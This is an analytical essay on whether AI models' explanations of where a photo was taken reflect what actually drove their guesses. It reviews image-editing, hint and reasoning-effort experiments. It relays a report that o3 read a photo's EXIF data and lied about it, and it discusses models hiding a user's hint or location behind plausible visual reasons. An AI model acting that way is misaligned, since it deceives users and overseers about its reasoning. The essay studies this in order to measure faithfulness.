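The paper doesn't state the number of photos, but the percentages fit about 20, in which case o3 went from nine close guesses to one. The medians leave out photos for which a model gave no usable address, so they hide part of the effect. Even so, o3 was usually within a few kilometres after the blurring. It seems to have needed the blurred clues to find the street, but not the general area. Since the researchers chose the clues and report only one combined result, the table can't show whether the clues o3 cited mattered more than the ones it didn't.

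Luo and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to whole photos. One photo shows street signs reading "Edgewood" and "Norwood". At a medium level of noise, o3 misread them as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", and its guess went wrong. With more noise, the guess partly recovered. They suggest that o3 could no longer read the signs at all and turned to other clues, which were still good enough. If so, o3 followed the signs as long as it could read something on them and used the other clues only when it couldn't, rather than weighing them all together. An explanation that listed the signs and the scenery as equally important would then have been misleading for that photo, even though both could support a guess. But this is only one photo, and o3 might have recovered by chance.

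### One cue, three edits

*GeoCloak* describes a system that removes, replaces and adds cues. First, o3 lists the visible cues that might support a location, gives each one's position in the photo and estimates its relevance from 0 to 1. The system picks one of these cues, and an image editor makes three altered versions of the photo: one with the cue removed, one with it replaced by something less informative or misleading, and one with a plausible new cue added. o3 then guesses the location of the original and of each altered version, and the system keeps the version whose guess is furthest from the original guess. The researchers showed the versions it kept to eight models, including o3.

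| Model | Right country, original | Right country, edited | Right city, original | Right city, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.70% | 72.18% | 28.64% | 9.35% |
| GPT-5 | 98.84% | 83.43% | 32.16% | 9.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.85% | 65.68% | 44.57% | 11.76% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.08% | 39.05% | 21.14% | 5.29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.93% | 49.70% | 16.57% | 2.94% |
| GPT-4o | 81.60% | 46.74% | 14.86% | 1.76% |
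| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.85% | 14.20% | 15.43% | 2.94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.70% | 10.05% | 12.57% | 1.18% |

The 172 photos come from DoxBench, so all of them show California and the right country is always the United States. For more than a quarter of them, o3 no longer named the United States after one part of the photo was edited. o3 had helped to choose the edits, but GPT-5, which had not, lost slightly more accuracy than o3 at the city level, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than o3 at both the city and country levels. The edits must therefore have changed evidence that several models use, not just exploited a quirk of o3.

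The results were similar on 600 street scenes from 60 cities worldwide, where o3's accuracy fell from 74.08 to 34.44 per cent for countries and from 58.02 to 24.08 per cent for cities.

In the photo from Columbus, Ohio, mentioned earlier, removing the main cue, a Tiffany & Co. shopfront near a Gucci one, left the guess unchanged. But when the editor instead added a plaque naming José Martí, the Cuban independence leader, the guess moved to Coral Gables, Florida, and the explanation changed with it.

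According to *GeoCloak*, the remaining cues made up for the missing shopfront. But Tiffany and Gucci have shops in many cities, so their shopfronts could hardly have identified Columbus. Perhaps the model recognized the street from something else and put the shopfront first because it was the most noticeable cue. The plaque is better evidence that the model uses the cues it cites, because the guess and the explanation both changed to match the edit. However, this shows only that the model used the plaque, not that it had used the shopfront.

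### Removing a cue does little, adding one does a lot

The researchers also compared the edits with one another, using o3 and the Californian photos. In the table, "furthest of three" means the system chose the edit that moved o3's guess the most.

| What happened to the photo | Country | State | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 97.70% | 72.41% | 28.64% | 13.37% |
| Top-ranked cue under a white patch | 95.52% | 66.96% | 25.41% | 9.82% |
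| Top-ranked cue blurred | 93.15% | 64.11% | 23.96% | 10.12% |
| Top-ranked cue removed | 95.56% | 68.45% | 22.13% | 11.86% |
| Top-ranked cue replaced | 75.86% | 46.57% | 15.39% | 9.25% |
| New cue added | 71.42% | 42.67% | 13.24% | 4.86% |
| Top-ranked cue, furthest of three | 72.18% | 39.64% | 9.35% | 3.14% |
| Random cue, furthest of three | 87.32% | 57.41% | 16.31% | 7.52% |
| Lowest-ranked cue, furthest of three | 96.51% | 65.74% | 20.63% | 10.59% |

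Removing the cue lowered o3's country accuracy by about 2 points, or roughly four photos, and its city accuracy by 6.5 points. Some of this drop may be chance. When the researchers added mild noise to the whole photo, o3's city accuracy was about 4 points higher than on the originals, and there is no reason to think that noise helps. Covering or blurring the cue had a similarly small effect.

Replacing the cue or adding a new one had a much larger effect than removing it. A small plaque or sign barely changes the overall look of a street, yet edits of this kind often moved the guess to another country. So o3 uses local details, at least when they contradict the rest of the scene, and doesn't rely only on a photo's overall resemblance to its training data.

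But a false cue can change the guess even if the true cue it replaced had no effect. Suppose that a photo contains ten weak signs of California and o3 cites one of them. Removing it leaves nine, and the guess doesn't change. Replacing it with a street sign in Romanian gives o3 a strong reason to guess Romania, which might outweigh the nine. The size of that shift depends on how strongly the new sign points to Romania, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the cue that o3 cited. Of the three edit types, only removal tests the original cue, and its effect is close to zero. That could be because other cues gave o3 the same information or because the cited cue never mattered.

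The way the system picks a cue makes even the removal result difficult to interpret. Each cue gets the score

0.8 × (1 − share of the photo that the cue covers) + 0.2 × stated relevance

and the system edits the one with the highest score. The researchers weighted size so heavily because they wanted small edits that would leave the photo looking natural. Suppose o3 lists a mountain ridge that covers 30 per cent of the photo, with a relevance of 0.95, and a litter bin that covers 2 per cent, with a relevance of 0.3 (invented figures). The ridge scores 0.75 and the bin 0.84, so the system edits the bin, although o3 rated the ridge as far more important. Among cues of similar size, relevance decides. A shop sign that covers 1 per cent and has a relevance of 0.9 would score 0.97 and beat the bin easily.

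In *GeoCloak*, the rows for random and lowest-ranked cues come closest to a control. Editing the top-ranked cue worsened the guess far more than editing the lowest-ranked one. The amount of picture altered probably doesn't explain this, because the lowest-ranked cues tend to be large. But a high rank reflects small size as well as relevance, and all three rows include replacements and additions. It may just be easier to paint convincing false lettering onto a small sign than to make a hillside look foreign. This comparison therefore isn't enough to tell whether o3 rated relevance accurately.

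Keeping the edit that moved the guess furthest adds a bias. o3's guesses vary somewhat from run to run, so the largest of three shifts will look large even if none of the edits had any effect. The bias seems to matter little for country accuracy, because adding a cue every time gave almost the same result as selection (71.42 against 72.18 per cent). Selection made more of a difference at the city level. The accuracy figures also miss shifts from one wrong city to another, and o3 named the wrong city for 71 per cent of the original photos.

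Listing cues is also different from explaining a guess. The system prompts o3 to list cues that could support a location, but o3 might list different ones if someone asked why it had just guessed San Diego. Beyond examples like the one from Columbus, the researchers did not compare explanations before and after the edits.

The same materials could support a much better test, which would rank the cues by stated relevance alone, use only removals, keep every edited photo regardless of effect, and ask o3 to explain its guess for both the original and edited versions. If removing cues it rated 0.9 changed the guess no more often than removing cues it rated 0.3, its ratings would not show which cues it used.

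### Edits chosen by another model

*GeoEdit* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,553 everyday photos of people eating, walking or resting, without obvious landmarks. A model separate from those being tested extracts the cues. A Bayesian network (a statistical model of how different features combine) then estimates the chance that someone could locate the photo, first with all the cues and then with one left out. The drop in this estimate is the cue's risk. In an invented example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives a risk of 0.15. The researchers run this removal test on the network and not on a VLM, so it measures how useful a cue ought to be.

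An automated editor then alters the riskiest cues, checks the result against a model that tries to locate the photo, and tries again if necessary. GPT-5.1 placed 61.9 per cent of the photos within 25 km of their true location before editing and 5.7 per cent afterwards. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 55.4 to 4.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7 to 7.9 per cent. The choice of edit matters a great deal, as it did with o3. In a comparison where a model wrote and carried out its own edits without the scoring or the checks, GPT-5.1 still placed 36.8 per cent of the photos within 25 km.

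The paper's main distance figures are doubtful. It reports a median error of 5,241 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the edited photos, but its accuracy table puts 58.8 per cent of the model's guesses within 2,500 km. If both figures describe the same guesses, one must be wrong, because the median would have to be below 2,500 km. This also weakens the paper's only result that bears on explanations. With a prompt to reason through the visual evidence, Gemini's median error on edited photos rose to 6,105 km. The edits may have misled its reasoning, as Yan and colleagues conclude, but they compare only distances and do not check whether the written reasoning cited the altered cues.

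### Changing what the signs say

Text is the easiest cue to test cleanly, because an experimenter can change what a sign says without moving the sign. In *From Pixels to Places*, masking the visible text in one set of photos reduced o3's city-level accuracy from 46.6 to 24.0 per cent and raised its median error from 3.7 to 187 km. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 48.8 to 21.0 per cent, and its median error rose from 2.6 to 111 km. These effects are far larger than the effect of removing o3's top-ranked cue from the Californian photos, perhaps because masking all the text removes many redundant cues at once.

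In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced text in photos as well as removing it. They made four edited versions of each of 5,111 photos. One version removes the selected text. The other three replace it with text that suits the real location, unrelated text that names no particular place, or text that points to the wrong place. The researchers then asked 20 models for coordinates. In the table, an exact guess scores 100, a guess about 138 km away scores 50, and a guess 1,000 km away scores below 1.

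| Version of the photo | Average error compared with text removed, 20 models | Score of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | not given | 64.01 |
| Text removed | – | 50.16 |
| Text that suits the location | 379 km smaller | 57.15 |
| Unrelated text | 959 km larger | 45.41 |
| Text pointing elsewhere | 1,577 km larger | 44.41 |

This experiment has a control that the others lack. The same editor inserted the suitable and the misleading text over the same signs, so damage to the picture can't easily explain the difference between them, which averages almost 2,000 km. The direction of the shift is also evidence, because for all 20 models the misleading text moved the guesses closer, on average, to the place it named. Depending on the model, between 6.5 and 20.1 per cent of guesses landed within 50 km of that place.

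So most guesses did not go to the place named on the sign. Unrelated text, which named no particular place, added more than half as much error as misleading text did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, unrelated text lowered the score almost as much as misleading text. Perhaps the models treated the language or style of the new words as evidence for another country, or unexpected words led them to give less weight to the rest of the scene. A model might therefore rely heavily on a sign without using the place name on it, even though a reader would assume it had.

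Text that identifies a place exactly, such as a street name or postcode, helped the models most when it was genuine and hurt them most when the researchers falsified it. Falsifying the text lowered the score by 42.2 per cent for photos with such text, and by 25.0 per cent for photos whose original text could have come from almost anywhere, such as a global brand name. Real signs can also mislead. One photo comes from Holland, Michigan, whose name suggests the Netherlands, but the rest of the scene looks North American.

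Li and colleagues asked for coordinates without any reasoning, so they had no explanations to compare, but these would be simple to add. When a false sign has moved the guess by 1,000 km, a faithful explanation has to mention the sign. If the model instead cites the architecture of the country it wrongly chose, the explanation is a rationalization. Researchers can judge this without knowing the model's inner workings.

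Landmarks may influence the guess in a similar way. According to *GeoContext* (2026), a study of the text that users add to a photo, *HoloGeo* (2026) reports that models give too much weight to visually salient landmarks and proposes two measures of this bias. A case from DoxBench is consistent with this. o3 still correctly located a photo of distinctive rock formations at the highest noise level that Luo and colleagues tried, although finer details had become unusable at much lower levels.

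### Telling the model about a cue

An experimenter can also add a true cue by describing it in words. Qian and colleagues did this with clues picked at random from EarthWhere's list for each photo. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without web search, on photos for which the answer was a place name.

Scores generally improved, but not steadily, and GPT-4o's fell at one point. The researchers attribute the fluctuations to some clues being more useful than others, and GPT-4o's drop to its being a weaker model. They did not compare the models' explanations with and without the clues. They also don't describe a control with clues from a different photo, which would show whether any plausible list of details prompts a model to examine the photo more closely.

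The test would reveal more about explanations if it separated the clues that a model had already cited from those it hadn't. Suppose GPT-5 cites left-hand traffic in its first explanation. If it used that clue, mentioning left-hand traffic in the prompt should change its guess little. If the guess improves a good deal, GPT-5 probably hadn't made much use of the clue the first time. But if the guess doesn't improve, that doesn't show that GPT-5 had used the clue, because the clue may be useless or redundant.

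Sometimes a cue matters only in combination with another. Luo and colleagues gave o3 two frames from a fixed camera's video, recorded in Los Angeles. Its guess was 3.2 km off with one frame and 2.6 km off with the other, but with both it named the exact address. Removing either frame would make that frame look decisive, even though the two presumably held much the same kind of evidence. When cues are redundant, removing either one makes it look irrelevant. The result of a removal test therefore depends as much on what else the model can see as on the cue itself.

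### Bollards, soil and road markings

None of these experiments isolates the cues that GeoGuessr players and o3 are best known for using. *GeoCloak* gives road markings as an example of a cue o3 might pick, but it reports only totals across all cue types. The experiment described earlier that masked vegetation and sky used CLIP, which doesn't write explanations. Researchers have focused mostly on text and landmarks, probably because these are easy to outline and have an obvious connection to a place.

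That leaves out many of the cues that models cite. In a tally by Luo and colleagues, o3 named street layout more often than any other clue, and an overlay could not cover it without hiding most of the street. A tally only shows what a model writes, but Luo and colleagues conclude from tallies of this kind that the models rely on the clues they name. Yet hiding the key clue in their own Cleveland photo did not change the guess.

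Bollards would be a good cue to test first, since they are small, easy to remove and more diagnostic than most scenery. An experimenter could replace Austrian bollards with French ones in a few hundred rural scenes without signs, and use a different Austrian bollard as the control. If o3 still guessed Austria and its explanations still cited the bollards, that would be direct evidence of rationalization for one of its most convincing kinds of cue. If its guesses moved to France, readers would have some reason to believe o3's explanations when they cite a bollard.

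## What influences the guess without being mentioned?

A model's explanation may leave out whatever affected its guess most, even if every cue it cites is in the photo, points to the right place and affected the guess. The missing influence may not be in the picture. Possibilities include the image file's metadata, the user's location, earlier chats, a web search, traits of the camera and memories of similar photos.

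Many prompts also keep a model from mentioning such influences. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, for example, instructs models to "Only mention objects that are relevant for the decision". A model that follows this instruction will leave out any influence that isn't an object in the picture, so the omission shows little about what the model would say if it could mention anything.

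### Metadata and web searches

Phones often save a photo's coordinates in its EXIF data, which is stored inside the image file. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) describes a benchmark that strips this data because a vision-language model could easily infer the location from it. Sam Patterson, the GeoGuessr player who narrowly lost to o3, planted false GPS coordinates in his files. He found that o3 ignored them and still located the scenes, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Willison reports in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that when Patterson reminded o3 to read the coordinates, it replied that they were in suburban Bangkok, "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo".

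Patterson's test shows that o3 could locate these scenes without true coordinates and didn't simply follow false ones, but it doesn't rule out that o3 sometimes uses metadata. The false coordinates were easy to reject because they pointed to Bangkok, which contradicted the scene, but o3 might have accepted coordinates in the next valley. It might also use true coordinates and then cite the coffee plants as its reason. A harder test would use false coordinates about 30 km away, in similar country, and measure whether the guess moves towards them.

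Willison argued that o3 had not read the EXIF data of his El Granada photo, because if it had, it would not have guessed Cambria first. This is convincing for that run. But he also relayed a Hacker News user's report that o3 had once read the EXIF data and lied about it, although the step was visible in the thinking trace. If the report is right, someone who read only o3's final explanation would have been misled.

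o3 searched the web in two of Patterson's five rounds. In the Austrian round it found a website that named the town, and Patterson thought that the search had probably helped. He thought it less important in the Irish round. He then reran both rounds without search and reported nearly identical guesses. So o3 didn't need the searches, but the website may still have settled its first Austrian guess. At least o3 mentioned the website, so this influence was not hidden.

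Patterson also checked what o3 wrote about signs and road lines. Slashdot quotes him as saying that most of it seemed accurate and that, given the excellent guesses, o3 "seems to arrive at the guesses from that information". Accurate descriptions and good guesses don't show this, because o3 could have recognized the places first and described the scenes afterwards.

### What o3 knew about its user

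Before his test, Willison switched off ChatGPT's memory so that o3 wouldn't use his earlier conversations. He discovered only later that o3 still had access to his approximate location, Half Moon Bay, just south of El Granada. o3's second guess included both towns, but its table of clues didn't mention the user's location.

Willison's location is a good candidate for an unmentioned influence. It can't have determined the whole answer, since o3 put Cambria first, but it may be why El Granada came second. Willison then removed the metadata from photos of rural Madagascar and urban Buenos Aires, both thousands of miles from his home, and tried those. o3 gave convincing answers for both, so it doesn't need the user to be near the place. The direct test would have been to give o3 the El Granada photo again with his location hidden, but Willison doesn't report doing that.

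Google's Gemini gave Willison a more open explanation, citing El Granada as its "current location context". He called this cheating and tried Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's developer interface, where it confidently guessed a restaurant patio in Cayucos, much further south. The two services may not have run the same model, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the location did produce the first answer, Gemini's explanation was more faithful than a list of poppies and cottages would have been. Similarly, o3 named the exact trailhead in a local photo for Patterson and, when he asked how, mentioned that he lived nearby.

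Alexander took more precautions in his test on Astral Codex Ten. He used one Street View scene and four unpublished photos of his own. He took screenshots of all five, pasted them into Microsoft Paint and saved them again to clear the metadata. He also mirrored them to make them harder to match with Street View. Only one came from within a thousand miles of where he was, presumably the dorm room in northern California. His location doesn't seem to have helped, since o3 suggested that the room was in Ohio.

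He used Piper's long prompt, which forbids o3 from looking at metadata or reasoning from the user's internet address, and tells it to flag any accidental use of them. This instruction might lead o3 to mention an influence it would otherwise omit. But flagging would also mean reporting that it broke a rule, which could make o3 less likely to do so.

One of Alexander's pictures was a close-up of brown water in the Mekong. o3 ranked the Mekong only fourth and gave as its reason that upstream dams had recently made the lower river bluer. When Alexander added in a new chat that the photo was from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first. This is some evidence that the stated reason had affected the first ranking, since it no longer applied to a photo that old. However, this was only one rerun, Alexander couldn't prove that o3 had carried nothing over from the first chat, and o3 still placed the photo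 over a thousand miles from the right stretch of river.

### Memory and assumptions

Unpublished photos can't have been in o3's training data, but many other pictures of the same place may have been. In Alexander's most impressive result, o3 placed a photo of rocks and a home-made flag near Gorak Shep in Nepal, on the trail to Everest Base Camp. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's follow-up post objected that Everest is the obvious place to plant a flag in that part of the world. If so, the guess depended partly on an assumption about where people take such photos, and less on the rocks.

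Alexander doubted this, because o3's reasoning was about the trail, not the base camp. He tested o3 on other vague mountain pictures. It recognized the upper slopes of Mount Fuji but mistook a close-up from Mount Olympus for a limestone trail in the American Midwest. When he gave it the full photo, it guessed Mont Ventoux in France, and Olympus was its third guess.

Another reader, Disordered Fermion, gave o3 ten photos without metadata, each in a separate chat. It correctly named Jerusalem, a resort in Costa Rica and Fort Frederick State Park in Maryland, but mistook central Illinois for the Japanese island of Honshu and an amusement park in New Jersey for Southern California. The suggestion that o3 does best at places that are often photographed came from this test. o3 may have learned what such places look like without remembering any particular photo. If so, "this resembles many pictures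 of the Everest trail" might be a more faithful explanation than a list of rock colours.

Memory of exact images is a bigger concern with public photos. Goedecke took his 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons, iNaturalist and a British and Irish photo archive, and readers suggested that the models already knew them. He replied that the models would have done better if they had. o3's errors were too large for it to have recalled where most of the photos were taken, but it may have recalled some of the photos it placed most accurately. Using only photos taken after a model's training ended would rule this out.

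### Google's camera

Street View scenes show the conditions on the day Google's car passed, as well as the camera traits that GeoGuessr players memorize. In comments collected by Willison (2025), Patterson mentions parts of Russia with smoke from forest fires and a road in Turkey in thick fog. A model that had learned these patterns could recognize the Turkish road from the fog but cite the hills instead.

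Developers have tried to make models use such traits openly. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes prompting a model to identify the generation of Google's car, along with details such as dirt specks or a snorkel (a raised air intake). It is less clear whether models use these traits when nobody asks about them.

Lists of cited cues can't show which uncited cues influenced a guess. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the cues in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning into 16 types, including roads, sky and vegetation, but has no separate type for the camera. It counts a cue as "decisive evidence" if guesses that cite it have an average error below 100 km. If Gemini recognized a country from the image quality but cited the architecture, this method would attribute the guess to the architecture.

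Willison's and Alexander's own photos show that o3 can locate a picture without clues from Google's camera. But those clues could still affect its guesses in benchmarks built from Street View, such as GeoRC. To test this, researchers could add the kind of stitching flaw found in Senegal's skies to scenes from a neighbouring country, and add a different flaw to the same scenes as a control. If only the first edit moved the guess to Senegal, and the model cited the soil as its reason, then the camera flaw influenced the guess without being mentioned. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

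### What a true hint does to the guess

In *GeoContext*, Yifan Zhang and Kai Wang measured a simpler influence, a remark from the user. They showed models street photos from 109 sites in 30 cities, with and without the hint "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place 0.5 to 6 km away. The hint was true but too coarse to give the answer. The models had to name an area and a building and could not answer "unknown".

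The five models were Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. On average, they gave the hinted place as their answer about a quarter of the time, with rates from 12.2 per cent for Gemini to 42.3 per cent for the smaller Qwen. The rate hardly depended on how far away the place was or whether people use it to say where they are. Models repeated the places that people use most 24.4 per cent of the time, and those that people almost never use 22.9 per cent.

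To see how closely the answers followed the hint, Zhang and Wang calculated

ratio = distance from the true site to the answer / distance from the true site to the hinted place

If the hinted place is 2 km from the site and the model names a building 1 km from the site, the ratio is 0.5. Repeating the hint gives a ratio of 1. A site counted as legible if at least half of the models' answers without a hint were within 1 km, so "legible" describes the models' success more than the sharpness of the photo.

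| Distance of the hinted place | Answers naming it, all sites | Median ratio, 65 illegible sites | Median ratio, 44 legible sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 27.4% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 22.1% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 24.6% | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Zhang and Wang conclude that where the image is illegible, "the answer is the hint". This is too strong, because only 29.6 per cent of answers at those sites named the hinted place. The median ratio can still be 1.00 if those answers have a ratio of exactly 1 and the others fall on both sides of it. Some of the others may have been drawn towards the hint without repeating it, but we can't tell how many from the median.

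There is better evidence that the hint changed the answers. Moving the hinted place from 0.5 to 6 km away multiplied the typical error by 2.8, even though the photos stayed the same. On the researchers' scale, this is 47 per cent of the way from ignoring the hint to always repeating it. At legible sites, a nearby hint also lowered Gemini's chance of getting within 1 km by 8.4 percentage points compared with no hint, after a correction for how the researchers had sorted the sites. The other four models showed no reliable loss.

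Warning the models that the user might be wrong made them repeat the hint less often at both kinds of site. It raised accuracy by 3.9 points at legible sites but made no clear difference at illegible ones, presumably because the models had little other evidence there. The warning also made answers less precise, with fewer identifying a building.

Zhang and Wang then had three of the models fill in a checklist of visible evidence before answering, covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain. The models almost always complied, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. At illegible sites, they repeated the user's hint in 22.1 per cent of answers both with and without the checklist. So a model can list the visible evidence in full and still rely just as much on the hint.

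The experiment measures the hint's influence on the models' answers, but it doesn't show whether they would have admitted using the hint, because the researchers didn't count acknowledgements. The prompt asked the models to give "clues" for their answers but told them to list only things they actually saw in the image. A model that followed this instruction could not have listed the hint, so it would be unfair to call the omission dishonest.

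In a second task, the same models judged whether a photo showed a scene within 150 metres of a named place, and listed the visible evidence "that led to your verdict". They accepted 69.9 per cent of the true claims and 37.7 per cent of the false ones. When the researchers replaced the photo with one from another continent, Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted 18.1 per cent of the claims (36 cases), while no other model accepted more than 3.5 per cent. The evidence Haiku listed in those cases would be worth reading, because nothing in the photo could have shown that the claim was true, but the paper reports only the models' verdicts and their confidence in them.

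### Do models admit to using a hint?

Researchers have studied this question mostly with text. The experiments go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). In one experiment, they arranged a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

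In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more favourable result from other researchers, who found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but tested only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

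*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives a typical design. The researchers first record the model's own answer, then add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a different option chosen at random. They score the reasoning only if the model switches to that option. The hint probably caused the switch, but a model can also change its answer by chance.

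The same study argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, suppose a user mentions Ljubljana, which leads the model to notice a bollard it had overlooked, and the bollard changes its guess to Slovenia. An explanation that cites only the bollard is incomplete, but it correctly names a cause. If the model would have guessed Slovenia from the hint alone, the same explanation is much more misleading. Counting mentions of the hint can't distinguish these cases, but painting out the bollard and rerunning the model with the hint could.

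Some related work uses pictures. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that text hints raised VLMs' scores on general visual questions, and that GPT-4o gained especially from implicit hints. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful only if it names the bias as a relevant factor, so explanations that omit or dismiss the bias are unfaithful. It also reports that in many unfaithful explanations, the reasoning pointed to the correct answer, but the model then gave the biased one. With a photo, the model would list good evidence for Austria and then answer with the place the user had mentioned. A reader could notice that mismatch, but would have no such warning if the model had rationalized the biased answer smoothly.

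### Measuring it with photos

The rates from text can't simply be applied to photos. A multiple-choice answer either switches to the hinted option or doesn't, while a guess on a map can move part of the way. One could measure this as

pull = 1 − (distance from the new guess to the hinted place / distance from the old guess to the hinted place)

The pull of a hint is how much closer it brings the guess to the hinted place, as a fraction of the original distance. If the old guess was 10 km from the hinted place and the new one is 4 km from it, the pull is 0.6. The pull is 1 if the model repeats the hint, 0 if the guess stays the same distance away, and negative if it moves farther away. Because guesses vary between runs, an experimenter would have to rerun the photos without a hint and subtract the average pull in those runs.

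The experimenter should then ask an open question, such as "What led you to this answer?", without telling the model to mention only visible things. They should count acknowledgements only where the hint seems to have mattered. Suppose the model's guess moves to the hinted place for 40 of 100 photos, and about 10 would have moved there anyway. If 12 of the 40 explanations name the hint as a reason, 28 leave it out. Even if all 10 chance cases are among those 28, the model left out the hint in 18 of the roughly 30 cases where it mattered, or 60 per cent.

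The hint should also reach the model in different ways. If the user writes "I took this near X" and the explanation omits the remark, little is hidden from the user, who already knows about it. Omitting coordinates in the file, a stored home location or a detail from an old chat hides more, because the user may not know that the model has them. An experimenter could compare these routes by supplying the same false location through each, close enough to the true one that the scene doesn't contradict it. The final explanation and any available reasoning should be scored separately, since the reported EXIF case suggests that a model can mention an influence in one but not the other.

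## Does the written reasoning come before the guess or after it?

If a model picks a place before it writes anything, its reasoning trace plays no part in the guess, even if the trace mentions every cue and hint available to the model. *Journey Before Destination* raises the possibility that, in visual reasoning generally, a model's internal state leads straight to the answer and the written chain only justifies it afterward.

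Alternatively, the model may work out the location as it writes. Given a photo of the Argentine road that a GeoRC champion explained, it might write that double yellow lines suggest the Americas and that two kinds of pole suggest Argentina, and only then conclude that the road is in Argentina. The two accounts predict different results when someone interferes with the reasoning.

| What the experimenter does | If the model works from cues | If it recognizes the place first |
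|---|---|---|
| Cuts the reasoning short | The guess is often different or worse | The guess is usually the final one already |
| Makes the model answer at once | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Changes a cue in the written reasoning | The guess changes to fit | The guess stays the same |

The prediction about changed cues is the least reliable, because a model takes its own words as input. A false cue in the text might change its guess even if it had already recognized the place. Both accounts can also be true of the same guess, if a model recognizes the country at once and then works out the town by reasoning.

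A model that recognizes a place before it writes anything may still have used the cues it later cites. For example, it might identify Slovenia from a bollard and then cite the bollard. That explanation would be faithful, even though writing it contributed nothing to the guess. Removing the bollard from the photo shows whether it affected the guess, and cutting or altering the written reasoning shows whether the writing did.

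### Asking for clues before the answer

Luo and colleagues gave their DoxBench photos to GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all running without a built-in reasoning stage. They asked for an address first with a plain prompt, then with one that told the model to reason about visual clues before answering.

The clue prompt raised the share of guesses within 564 metres by an average of 4.91 percentage points on photos for which a model had already given a usable address. It seems to have helped mainly by preventing very bad guesses. Claude Sonnet 4's mean error fell from 154 to 24 km, while its median error fell only from 9.0 to 6.6 km. Part of the drop in the mean may have occurred because Sonnet no longer gave a usable address for roughly 2 per cent of these photos. When the models could make three guesses, however, Claude Opus 4's share within 564 metres fell slightly, from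 18.93 to 18.34 per cent.

Accuracy on the photos that the models had declined to locate started at zero, because the models had given no address. With the clue prompt, they gave addresses for 74 to 100 per cent of these photos, so some were bound to be right. Luo and colleagues put the average gain at 11.17 points, but the four gains in their table average only about 5.5. Either way, the models may have declined for privacy reasons, and the new prompt may only have made them more willing to answer. The 4.91-point gain is therefore better evidence that writing out clues improves a guess.

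In the same study, one model also listed the clues and passed the list to another model. With GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout, this raised precise accuracy on the already answered photos by a further 6.43 points over the clue prompt. The second model had the clues before it guessed, but the first may have already recognized the place and picked clues that revealed it.

So written clues can improve a guess, at least for models that don't reason by default. The gain is modest, though, and the experiment doesn't show how much o3 depends on its own reasoning.

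### More effort, similar guesses

Qian and colleagues used EarthWhere to test how OpenAI's models perform when set to put more or less effort into reasoning. In one task, models must choose the right country from four options, usually neighbours. Going from medium to high effort improved o3's accuracy by only 1.3 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 1.47 per cent with web search and 2.51 per cent without.

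We would expect this if the models recognize the country early. But medium effort may already be enough to examine all the useful detail in a picture, and Qian and colleagues note that many of these images contain little detail. A fairer test would include a setting with no reasoning.

They also varied the effort, with web search on, for photos whose answer is a place name, often a street or town. In the table, "clue use" is the weighted thinking score, which measures how many of the clues from geolocation videos appear in the visible reasoning as support for the guess.

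| Model and photo source | Answer score at low, medium, high effort | Clue use at low, medium, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Bilibili | 25.4, 26.5, 28.1 | 0.092, 0.232, 0.310 |
| GPT-5, YouTube | 81.9, 83.1, 75.6 | 0.179, 0.223, 0.315 |
| o3, Bilibili | 23.5, 26.8, 22.0 | 0.461, 0.496, 0.548 |
| o3, YouTube | 77.2, 79.7, 90.1 | 0.704, 0.585, 0.675 |
| o4-mini, Bilibili | 15.2, 19.8, 20.8 | 0.381, 0.376, 0.347 |
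| o4-mini, YouTube | 63.6, 72.9, 67.4 | 0.737, 0.625, 0.606 |

If the written clues were producing the guesses, clue use and answer scores should rise and fall together more than they do. On the Bilibili photos, GPT-5's clue use more than tripled between low and high effort, but its answer score rose by less than 3 points. On the YouTube photos, its clue use rose while its answers got worse. o4-mini's answers on the Bilibili photos improved while its clue use fell.

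There are other explanations, however. GPT-5 supplied only summaries of its reasoning, so its clue use of 0.092 may be low because the summaries left out clues that the model had written down. More effort may also lead to more web searches. The YouTube scores are also based on very few photos. The set has 122, and the percentages for the coordinate task are consistent with 96 photos, which would leave about 26 with place-name answers. o3's rise from 79.7 to 90.1 would then amount to fewer than three photos.

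Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium improved the three models' place-name answers by an average of 14.0 per cent on Bilibili and 5.9 per cent on YouTube, but raising it from medium to high brought no further gain. Perhaps the models recognize countries quickly but need some written steps to find a street.

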